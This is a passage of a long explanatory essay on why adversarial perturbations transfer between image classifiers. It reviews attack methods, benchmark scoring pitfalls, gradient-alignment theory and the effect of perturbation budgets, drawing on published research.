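# Why some adversarial perturbations transfer between models far better than others

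## What does it mean for an adversarial perturbation to transfer, and how is it measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard example, the model classifies photographs and the change is a faint pattern of noise that a person would barely notice. An attacker normally needs access to the model's inner workings to compute such a pattern. But a pattern computed on one model often works on a second model that the attacker has never seen, with different weights and sometimes a quite different design. Researchers call this transfer.

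Transfer is a security problem because keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect the model. It is also puzzling, since two separately trained networks have no obvious reason to fail on the same noise. How well perturbations transfer depends heavily on the method used to compute them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of methods, mostly using a single network to compute the perturbations and always applying the same size limit. VGG-16, an unseen network, misclassified 36.5% of the images perturbed by one method and 98.8% of those perturbed by another.

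In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an input could flip a network's answer, and that the same changes often flipped the answers of networks trained on other parts of the data. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for both effects and a way to compute such perturbations that takes very little computation. Most later methods still start from that technique.

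### Gradients, budgets and attacks

An image classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x as input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. The classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, for each possible class. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the most probable class is the model's prediction.

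The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how badly that output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0.

During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the *input*, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. This gradient has one entry for each of the 150,528 brightness values. The sign of an entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss changes.

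Without a limit, the attacker could swap the photograph for another one, so each experiment sets a perturbation budget, ε. Most papers limit the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single brightness value. With ε = 16/255, no value may change by more than 16 of the 255 steps between black and full intensity. Some papers instead limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which measures the overall size of the perturbation. (Dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives the RMSE, a typical change per value.) Two perturbations under the same L∞ limit can differ a good deal in L2 size.

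Goodfellow's method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε, however little it affects the loss.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, which Alexey Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes T smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

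$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x_0 = x, \qquad \alpha = \epsilon / T$$

Here Π clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but may start from a random point inside the budget rather than from the clean image. Taking several steps instead of one makes the attack much more effective against the model that supplies the gradients. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FGSM made that model err on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%.

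In a transfer attack, the model f in these formulas is the surrogate, which the attacker can access in full. The attacker then submits the finished image to the target model once. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. A targeted attack therefore lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. With 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, which helps explain why targeted transfer is much rarer.

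### Success rate and transfer rate

The most common score is the attack success rate, the share of perturbed inputs that the target model gets wrong. Another is the transfer rate, which takes only the perturbed inputs that fool the surrogate and measures the share that also fool the target. Papers don't always make clear which one they report, and the two can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite order. Here are invented counts for two attacks on 1,000 images that both models classify correctly before the attack.

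| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the surrogate | 200 | 1,000 |
| Images that fool the target | 200 | 500 |
| Images that fool both | 180 | 500 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 50% |
| Transfer rate | 90% | 50% |

Attack A fools the surrogate on only 200 images, but 90% of those perturbations also fool the target. Attack B fools the surrogate on every image, and half of its perturbations transfer. Somebody who wants to break the target will choose B, but A may be more interesting to somebody who wants to know whether the two models share weaknesses. Part of A's high transfer rate may come from the images rather than the perturbations, though, because the images that a weak attack can flip are probably ones that both models already found difficult.

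Both scores also depend on the target having been right before the attack, as it was in the invented example. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks that don't use inside access to the target, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) define an untargeted success as any prediction other than the true label. They note that this fits the usual practice of attacking only images that the model classifies correctly.

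Where researchers skip that selection, the success rate absorbs mistakes that have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose the target errs on a share b of the clean images and on a share s of the perturbed ones. If no perturbation happens to repair a mistake, then the share of originally correct images that the attack flipped is

$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

For a good classifier b is small and the correction hardly matters. For a poor one it can change the whole picture.

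### The design of the 2026 benchmark

The tests by Wang and colleagues, published in February 2026, are the largest recent attempt to run transfer methods under the same conditions. They use 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with a true label and a preassigned wrong label for targeted attacks. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Perturbations are limited to 16/255 in the L∞ norm, with a step size of 1.6/255. Untargeted attacks run for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

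Each perturbed image then goes to 13 models. Eight are ordinary classifiers. Four of these (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) are convolutional networks, which build their answer from small local patterns. The other four (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The remaining five models are defences. The adversarially trained model, labelled AT in the tables, was trained on perturbed images so that it would resist them. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to clean the image before passing it to a classifier.

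Methods that transform the image, change the loss, alter the surrogate or combine several surrogates build on MI-FGSM by default. MI-FGSM is a version of I-FGSM with momentum, in which each step follows a running sum of past gradients. The score in the tables for a random-resizing method, for example, therefore usually reflects both resizing and momentum, so the fair comparison is with MI-FGSM rather than plain I-FGSM.

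The "average" column overstates transfer because it includes the surrogate. FGSM averages 30.3% in that column and I-FGSM 27.7%, but the I-FGSM average includes 99.6% on ResNet-50, the surrogate. Over the 12 unseen models, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, so the gap grows from under 3 points to 7. The distortion is worse for attacks that use four surrogates, since all four count towards the average. The basic four-model attack drops from 66.8% to 52.2% when only the nine unseen models are counted.

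The success rate itself is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues define an attack as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, but their scoring formula counts every wrong answer on a perturbed image, even if the model also got the clean image wrong. They give no clean accuracy for any of the 13 models. The problem shows in the adversarially trained target, whose reported rate is 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, and barely changes for most of the weaker methods. Taken literally, the I-FGSM results would mean that the model trained to resist perturbations is easier to fool than any of the ordinary unseen classifiers, whose highest rate is 36.5%.

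It is much more likely that this model gets about 40% of images wrong even without an attack. The benchmark takes the model from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which studies how to do adversarial training with less compute. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and it did here. The paper's ImageNet model trained against perturbations of 2/255 classified 60.90% of clean images correctly, and the one trained at 4/255 classified 55.45%, so their clean error rates were 39.1% and 44.6%. The first is almost exactly the error rate the benchmark reports under a weak attack. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the benchmark uses different images and doesn't specify which of the two models it took, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

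If 39.1% is the right baseline, the correction above means that I-FGSM flips about 1% of the images that the adversarially trained model had classified correctly. The best result in the table of gradient-based methods, 49.7%, corresponds to about 17%. The raw scores differ by a quarter, while the corrected scores differ by a factor of about 17, though the exact ratio means little because the lower score is so close to zero. For comparison, *Fast is better than free* reports that a direct PGD attack on the 2/255 model, with full access and a budget of only 2/255, raised its error to 56.6%. Baseline error probably inflates the scores for randomised smoothing too, but by less, since they are between 26% and 28% under most weak methods. HGD does not have this problem, as its score under I-FGSM is 5.9%.

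In the tables for targeted attacks, the figure for the adversarially trained model is between 0.0% and 0.2% in nearly every row. Such low figures would be impossible if these tables also counted every error, so they must count only images that the model assigned to the chosen class, even though the paper gives a single formula. One row, for a method called OPS, shows 45.2%, which the paper does not explain.

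The benchmark is still useful. Comparing methods on the same ordinary classifier is fairly safe, because the classifier's clean error is the same in every row. Comparing targets is riskier, and small differences in the AT and RS columns deserve more attention than their size suggests.

### What else spoils a comparison

Even when the counting is right, a new attack can look better than it is if its inventors compare it with a weak one. Wang and colleagues found that several recent methods, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, scored below VMI-FGSM, a method from 2021.

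*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, a benchmark that covers more than 30 methods and 25 models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. Ten networks take turns as the surrogate. The benchmark avoids the clean-error problem by using 5,000 images that every target classifies correctly, though these are presumably rather easy images. It reports the targets' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

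Li and colleagues found that the measured benefit of a transfer method can depend on the base attack it is added to. When they added NAA, which attacks the internal features of the surrogate, to plain I-FGSM, average target accuracy fell from 91.58% to 72.65%, an advantage of about 19 points. They then used a stronger base that combined momentum with several random changes to the image. This base alone brought accuracy down to 42.42%, and adding NAA gave 42.60%. Testing only on I-FGSM would not have shown that NAA's advantage disappears with a stronger base.

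Comparisons can also mislead when attacks use unequal amounts of computation. Nearly all of an attack's computation goes into gradients, and methods with the same number of steps may compute very different numbers of them. I-FGSM needs one gradient per step, while the variance-tuning method VT adds random noise to the image and computes the gradient 20 times per step. Li and colleagues compared VT and two similar methods, IR and TAIG, with simple baselines that used the same random changes and the same number of gradients but only averaged the gradients. The baselines outperformed all three methods. Most of the methods' improvement therefore seems to come from averaging, and rather little from the ideas they are named after.

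Suya and colleagues argue that attacks should be compared at equal running time rather than equal numbers of steps, because a real attacker cares about time. In their targeted tests on the network DenseNet-201, the attack SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM when both ran for 100 steps. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast, and it did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of images.

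Their tests also show how arbitrary the usual step counts are. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it ran for enough steps. An attacker also cannot easily tell from the surrogate when to stop. Success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still rising. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked at around ten steps, but the surrogate's loss kept rising long after that.

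The Wang benchmark's 10-step convention may therefore disadvantage methods that start slowly. Keeping a fixed step count is still reasonable, since running time depends on hardware and code quality. Suya and colleagues concede this. Reporting the number of gradient evaluations would be a sensible compromise.

Easy test conditions also hide differences between attacks. With ordinary targets and a generous perturbation budget of 16/255, Suya and colleagues found that almost every untargeted attack had a success rate close to 100%, which left no room to rank them. At 8/255, some attacks fell below 60%. Against an adversarially trained target, the best and worst methods differed by about 30 percentage points.

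Other problems are more mundane:

- **Old weights.** "ResNet-50" names a design, and several sets of trained weights exist for it. Wang and colleagues note that the popular software library torchvision has updated its ResNet weights with a training recipe that makes the models harder to fool. A paper that attacks the old weights will report higher numbers than one that attacks the new ones, with no difference in method.
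- **Perturbations that never become image files.** During an attack the pixel values are fractions. With steps of 1.6, a value that moved up seven times and down three ends 6.4 levels above where it began, and an ordinary image file can store only 6. JPEG compression alters the picture further. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every image in a standard format before testing it, since that is what a real target would receive.
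- **Missing preprocessing.** Classifiers in use often resize and crop an image first. Many papers skip this. When Li and colleagues put it back, the average accuracy of targets under an I-FGSM attack from ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. That is a small effect, but it consistently flatters the attacker when left out.

Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues tried to set rules for such tests in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022). According to Suya and colleagues, that work focused on how well defences hold up against untargeted attacks at a fixed budget, and on how visible different perturbations are under the same norm limit. A larger group followed it with *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, published in a journal in 2025. It is a little discouraging that the 2026 benchmark still found the same unfair comparisons after the field had had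 guidelines for some years.

### A flat line in medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much an unmeasured baseline can mislead. The researchers attacked seven image classifiers (four convolutional networks and three transformers) on four medical image collections: tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They used seven attack methods and five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, for 3,500 combinations. They then tested each perturbation on the other models of the same family.

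The budget seemed to make almost no difference. At budgets from 2/255 (practically invisible) to 32/255 (plainly visible), the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on unseen convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on unseen transformers. Across all combinations, the correlation between success rate and the L2 size of the perturbation was about 0.03. Curl and colleagues conclude that success and perturbation size measure separate things, and that medical systems need tests with several metrics.

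The models may have misclassified many of the medical images even without an attack, which would make that finding less remarkable. They carried weights from training on ImageNet, and Curl and colleagues did not fine-tune them on the medical images. A network trained to distinguish everyday objects and animals would not be expected to distinguish kinds of tissue. Its outputs also don't match the task, since it chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes while the tissue collection has nine, and the paper does not explain how the models came to give medical labels. A classifier that guesses at random among nine classes is wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

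The study defines success as the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the perturbation, so inputs that it already got wrong without the perturbation would also count as successes. The paper does not report the models' accuracy on clean images, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. The accuracy it lists among its metrics is accuracy under attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that the convolutional networks misclassified 75% of the clean images. If the success rate then rose from 75.5% to 79.0%, it would look nearly flat on a plot, but the share of correct answers the attack destroyed would have risen eightfold, from 2% to 16%.

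The six methods that use a single surrogate, from one-step FGSM to the much more elaborate VMI-FGSM, also all scored between 80.5% and 81.4% on unseen models. On the Wang benchmark, however, I-FGSM and VMI-FGSM differ by 34 points on VGG-16. Methods that differ this much elsewhere should not score so similarly here unless most of the score comes from something they share, probably the clean images.

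The attacks caused some of the errors, because the error rate on the convolutional surrogates themselves was 93% to 94%, well above the rate on unseen models. Clean mistakes therefore cannot account for everything. Another possible explanation is that medical images are so fragile that a perturbation of 2/255 already does nearly all the damage. The published numbers are not enough to separate these explanations, but running the same models once on the unperturbed images (ε = 0) would largely do so.

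## What does a simple gradient calculation predict about transfer?

A short calculation gives a first idea of why some perturbations transfer and others do not. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) approximated the target's loss as a linear function of the input near the original image and calculated how much a perturbation computed on a surrogate would raise that loss.

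### The formula

Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at the original image x, and ĝ for the surrogate's gradient at the same image. If the perturbation δ is small, the target's loss afterwards is roughly

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta \cdot g$$

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know g, so they choose the δ that raises the *surrogate's* loss most. Under an L2 limit, the best choice is a step of length ε straight along the surrogate's gradient, δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂. Putting this into the first formula gives the loss that the attack adds on the target:

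$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2} = \epsilon \times \lVert g \rVert_2 \times \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. The attacker controls ε, up to a limit. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖₂, measures how steeply the target's loss can rise, and it depends on how the target was trained. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. The cosine, called the gradient alignment, is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. An attacker can change the alignment by picking another surrogate, but can't measure it without access to the target.

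In a direct attack on the target, the cosine is 1, so the added loss is ε‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's added loss that a transferred attack of the same size produces. If the loss were linear, a transferred attack would need a perturbation 1/cos θ times as large to match a direct one. That would be twice as large for a cosine of 0.5 and fifty times as large for a cosine of 0.02.

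Under an L∞ limit, the best step is the FGSM step, ε times the sign of ĝ. Each pixel where the two gradients have the same sign adds ε|gᵢ| to the target's loss, and each pixel where the signs differ subtracts ε|gᵢ|. The total change therefore depends on which signs agree and how sensitive the target's loss is to each pixel, not on the exact angle between the gradients.

Take an image with just two pixels, a target gradient of (3, 4) and ε = 0.1.

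| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine | Loss added, L2 attack | Loss added, L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target itself | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

When the surrogate gradient is (4, 3), the L2 attack loses 4% of its effect, while the L∞ attack loses none because both signs are correct. When the surrogate gradient is (4, −3), the L2 attack has no effect. The L∞ attack gains 0.3 on the first pixel but loses 0.4 on the second, making the target slightly *more* confident in the correct answer.

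The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but transfer between two models is often much better in one direction than in the other. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) explains this by the size of the gradients. If model B has a much larger gradient than model A, the same budget does more damage to B than to A.

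### The variability of the surrogate's loss

Demontis and colleagues add another quantity, which does not come out of the formula. Suppose the attacker trains the same kind of surrogate many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. The loss on a given image will vary from one surrogate to the next, and V is the variance of those values:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\hat\ell(x,y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\hat\ell(x,y)\right]^2$$

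The average is over the training samples D. If V is large, much of the surrogate's loss surface depends on the particular sample it was trained on, and an attack may climb to a peak that the target's loss surface does not have.

V captures this only indirectly. It compares loss values, while the attack follows gradients, and two surrogates can have the same loss at an image but have gradients that point in different directions. V also depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. Doubling all the scores leaves the predictions unchanged but, under the loss used in the paper, doubles the gradient and quadruples V. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing either quantity across different types of model.

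### Tests on digits and malware

The first test used the 8s and 9s from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They then attacked 1,000 test images, with L2 limits of up to 5 on the perturbations and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They repeated this ten times with different splits of the data.

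The second test used DREBIN, a set of about 120,000 legitimate Android apps and 5,000 malicious ones. Each app is represented as a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add at most 30 features to a malicious app and could not remove any, since removing one might break the malware.

The researchers trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of each type of classifier. The high-complexity version had little or no regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and the low-complexity version had more. Three types were linear (a linear support vector machine or SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression). They also used an SVM with an RBF kernel, which allows a curved boundary, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision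 trees, served only as targets.

On the digits, low-complexity surrogates transferred better for every type. These are the average error rates of the 12 targets at ε = 2:

| Type of surrogate | High complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge regression | 21% | 43% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

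The targets' error on clean images was only 1% to 3%, so the baseline problem in the medical-image study hardly matters here. Binomial tests over the ten repetitions gave p-values below 0.01 on the digits and at most 0.02, the value for nine wins out of ten, on the malware. But the ten splits overlapped and came from the same data set, so the tests are weak evidence about other data.

Gradient alignment helps to explain the advantage of low-complexity models. For two linear SVMs trained on separate sets of digits, the average cosine between their gradients was 0.88 when both had low complexity, but only 0.14 when both had high complexity.

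High-complexity models were also easier to attack. At ε = 1, a direct attack made the high-complexity linear SVM err on 96% of images and the low-complexity one on 19%. Because low-complexity models were better surrogates as well as harder targets, transfer was much stronger in one direction. At ε = 2, perturbations computed on the low-complexity SVM fooled the high-complexity one 80% of the time, while the reverse attack succeeded 11% of the time, even though the cosine was about a third in both directions.

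To check whether gradient alignment tracks transfer, Demontis and colleagues first compared the perturbation computed on each surrogate with the one computed on the target. On the digits, the similarity of the two perturbations had a correlation of 0.99 with the gradient alignment. A high correlation is expected here because six of the ten models with gradients were linear, and the best L2 perturbation for a linear model is its gradient, rescaled, so the comparison comes close to measuring the same thing twice. The more useful check compares alignment with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. That correlation was 0.91 on the digits and 0.69 on the malware.

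The experiments were a favourable test of the formula because the linear approximation is exact for most of the models, apart from the limits on pixel values. The formula doesn't apply to the random forests, which have no gradient to align with. Yet at ε = 1 they were the easiest targets to fool by transfer, with error rates around 50%, no better than guessing between two digits. The researchers found one tree that tested whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, a threshold the attack had crossed by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

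### Almost perpendicular gradients

In the digit experiments the average cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.88, but they can be far smaller in large image classifiers. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Yanpei Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between different networks. Demontis and colleagues cite this work as support for the cosine measure, which is a generous reading, since Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as almost orthogonal.

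Yet untargeted perturbations transferred well between those networks. One-step sign attacks with an RMSE of about 23, on the 0 to 255 scale, cut the accuracy of unseen networks to between 8% and 46%.

This contradicts the formula less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, an ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so an average cosine of 0.02 is tiny but well above chance.

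The other reason is that transfer attacks use much larger perturbations than a direct attack needs. In the same study, direct attacks with an RMSE between 1.2 and 1.6 fooled the network they targeted on every image, while the unseen networks kept an accuracy of 84% or more. An RMSE of 23 is 15 to 19 times as large, and even the smaller perturbations were presumably larger than most images required. These results are roughly consistent with a cosine of 0.02 if that cosine means that transfer needs a perturbation fifty times the *minimum* size for a direct attack.

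Still, a linear approximation is unreliable over such distances. Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's loss gradient in both directions. Moving against the gradient should have made the correct label more secure, but it also led to a mistake, and over a much shorter distance than moving in a random direction did. They attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the distortion grows.

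The next term in the approximation shows how that can happen. If h is the curvature of the target's loss along the perturbation, an L2 attack adds about

$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 h$$

In the example with surrogate gradient (4, −3), the first term is zero. If h were 20, the second term would add 0.1 at ε = 0.1 and 1.6 at ε = 0.4. A perturbation with a large budget can therefore work on a target whose gradient is perpendicular to it.

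### Changing the alignment on purpose

Gradient alignment and transfer could be correlated because of something else that similar models share. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained pairs of LeNets, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits, eight pairs to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that misaligned gradients also reduce transfer in the much larger VGG-16. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, although training networks this way may change more than the direction of their gradients.

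Adam, Smirnov and colleagues point out that an attacker who has both models can attack them together even if their gradients are perpendicular, by moving halfway between the two gradients. They calculate that fooling a model this way takes twice the perturbation. Measured by L2 size, however, the perturbation only needs to be about 1.4 times as large, because the halfway direction is at 45° to each gradient and so keeps 71% of a direct attack's effect on each model.

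*TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train groups of models that resist transfer, points out that two models can have perpendicular gradients at almost every point and still have decision boundaries that lie very close together. A perturbation that crosses one boundary then crosses the other too. The paper proves that low gradient alignment guarantees low transfer only if both losses are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly.

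The paper also proves a lower limit on how often attacks transfer. This limit rises with alignment but is too weak to be very informative about real networks. If the models are flawless, the attack always fools the surrogate, and one small term is negligible, as the paper assumes, the limit is at most about 1 − √(2 − 2s), where s is the *smallest* cosine over all inputs. This is above zero only if s is more than one half, and the averages that Liu and colleagues measured were far below that.

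### Can alignment predict transfer in deeper networks?

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved copies of five kinds of deep network throughout their training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They measured each copy's alignment with the targets on clean images and how well its perturbations transferred. Higher alignment went with better transfer for every pair of surrogate and target. But in many cases transfer got worse late in training while alignment hardly fell, and they conclude that alignment is "not a perfect proxy".

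They also fitted a regression that predicts the targets' accuracy under attack from alignment, its square, the curvature of the surrogate's loss and a constant for each surrogate design. It explained 68% of the variation in that accuracy. Alignment alone must explain less, because the curvature and the constants account for part of that figure. The p-values, all below 0.001, are probably too small, because successive copies of one network are far from independent observations.

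In later work, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested surrogates adversarially trained with increasingly large perturbations, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. As the training perturbations grew, alignment with the ordinary targets fell steadily but transfer at first improved, so the surrogate with the highest cosine was not the one that transferred best. On ImageNette, with an attack budget of 16/255, success against VGG-16 was 61.7% from an ordinary surrogate and 96.5% from an adversarially trained one. Transfer got worse only when the training perturbations were larger still. Zhang and colleagues attribute the early gain to a smoother surrogate loss, which at first outweighed the drop in alignment.

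*FlyHack* (2026) reports an odder result from tests on 50 simulated versions of a fly's visual system and six small convolutional networks. At a fixed perturbation limit, perturbations transferred between convolutional networks of the same size half the time, even though the average cosine between their gradients was slightly negative (−0.08). That transfer rate comes from only 24 outcomes, so it is weak evidence. The fly models had an average cosine of 0.14 and a transfer rate of 61%. When perturbations were instead scaled to each surrogate's own weak point, the convolutional networks had the higher transfer rate, at 29% against 15% for the fly models.

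These comparisons all use averages. Predicting how a particular perturbation will affect a particular target is harder, according to *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), which tested perturbed images on 100 target models. Even retraining the surrogate from different random weights noticeably changed the estimates of which perturbations would transfer.

### Which cosine, and measured where?

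Part of the problem may be how researchers measure alignment. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that puts different filters in front of one model, squares the cosine between gradients and treats high values as a sign of high transfer. That seems wrong for opposed gradients. A cosine of −1 becomes 1 when squared, but the linear formula predicts that the attack would lower the target's loss in that case.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) objects that a cosine over the full gradient counts every pixel, even though many pixels barely affect the output of models trained to resist attacks. Those pixels have gradients close to zero, so they contribute little to the cosine. The objection has more force for L∞ attacks, which move a pixel by the full ε even if the surrogate's gradient there is tiny. Transfer then depends on whether the two models' gradients have the same sign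 at the pixels that affect the *target's* output.

Most studies also measure the cosine on the clean image, but an iterative attack takes nearly all its steps elsewhere. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) measures the alignment at each step of attacks on radar signal classifiers, using a ResNet-18 surrogate and three targets with quite different designs. For all four attack methods compared, alignment rose quickly over roughly the first eight steps and then fell considerably. VMI-FGSM stayed better aligned than the paper's own method for almost all of the later phase. The researchers attribute this to narrow regions of the loss that the models happen to share, and argue that such alignment is fragile. The cosine alone can't show whether they are right, because it describes the slope at one point and not how far that slope continues.

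## How much does the size of the perturbation matter?

In the linear formula, the increase in the target's loss is proportional to ε, so larger perturbations should transfer better, and they usually do. But "size" can mean the budget ε, the overall change the attack makes within that budget (its L2 norm or RMSE), or the smallest change that would have fooled the surrogate.

For a single image, the attack's budget, the size of the perturbation it produces, and the smallest size that fools the surrogate can differ widely. An attack with a budget of 16 might change the pixel values by an RMSE of 7, even though an RMSE of 1.5 would have fooled the surrogate.

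### Success at larger budgets

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how perturbation size affects transfer between two copies of the network Inception-v3 trained from different random starting weights. They used one copy to perturb 1,000 ImageNet images and tested the results on the other. The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM and a version of I-FGSM that aims for the class the model considers least likely.

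The transfer rate rose with the perturbation budget ε for all three attacks. When ε went from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%.

Direct attacks with FGSM also level off early. Kurakin and colleagues report that the attacked model's error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32, so making the perturbation 16 times as large hardly changed the error rate.

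A simple model explains most of this. Suppose the attacker fixes a direction for each image and moves along it. The distance at which a classifier first makes a mistake is the image's threshold for that classifier, and the success rate at a given size is the share of images with a smaller threshold. Thresholds on the surrogate are mostly tiny, so its success rate levels off early. Thresholds on the target are larger and more spread out, so its success rate is still rising at size 16.

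*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer curve. Its models are deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or synthetic, and the attack is meant to make them classify synthetic images as real. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the target was a DenseNet-121. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares each perturbed image with its original and equals 1 if they are identical.

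| Budget | Success on the target | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.23% | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 15.35% | 0.79 |
| 16/255 | 43.38% | 0.60 |

Each doubling of the budget nearly tripled the success rate. These numbers are a baseline for the paper's own method. Pei and colleagues describe the attack only as "traditional", so it is unclear which one they ran. A detector with two possible answers also differs a good deal from an ImageNet classifier with 1,000.

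Larger budgets made the images look less like the originals. The competition the method was developed for penalized this by multiplying each success by the image's structural similarity to the original (SSIM). Even so, the largest budget scored highest, at roughly 0.26 per image, compared with 0.12 at 8/255 and 0.05 at 4/255. But on some images, the traditional attack failed to transfer even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

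The nearly flat curve that Curl and colleagues found for medical images is an exception, probably because it includes mistakes the models made without any attack.

### Which budget should a benchmark use?

The conventional budget on ImageNet has long been 16/255, and Wang and colleagues still used it in 2026, citing "common practice". Other recent work uses smaller budgets. TA-Bench and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) both use 8/255, and Pei and colleagues used 4/255.

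The perturbation size, ε, can change which attack looks best. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, compared 12 attacks on 18 target models and found that the attacks' ranking changed with ε. The best attack at ε = 16/255 may therefore not be the best at 8/255.

For one attack, IR, which penalises interactions between different parts of the perturbation, transfer to convolutional networks got worse when the budget rose from ε = 16 to ε = 32. Part of the drop could come from the metric, since Yu and colleagues report the transfer rate rather than the attack success rate. If the larger budget fools the surrogate on additional, harder images that don't transfer, the transfer rate falls even though the attack still fools the target on as many images as before.

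### How much of the budget does an attack use?

An attack that changes a single pixel value by 16 has the same L∞ size as one that changes every value by 16. At ε = 16, FGSM changes nearly every value by 16, so its RMSE is close to the maximum of 16.

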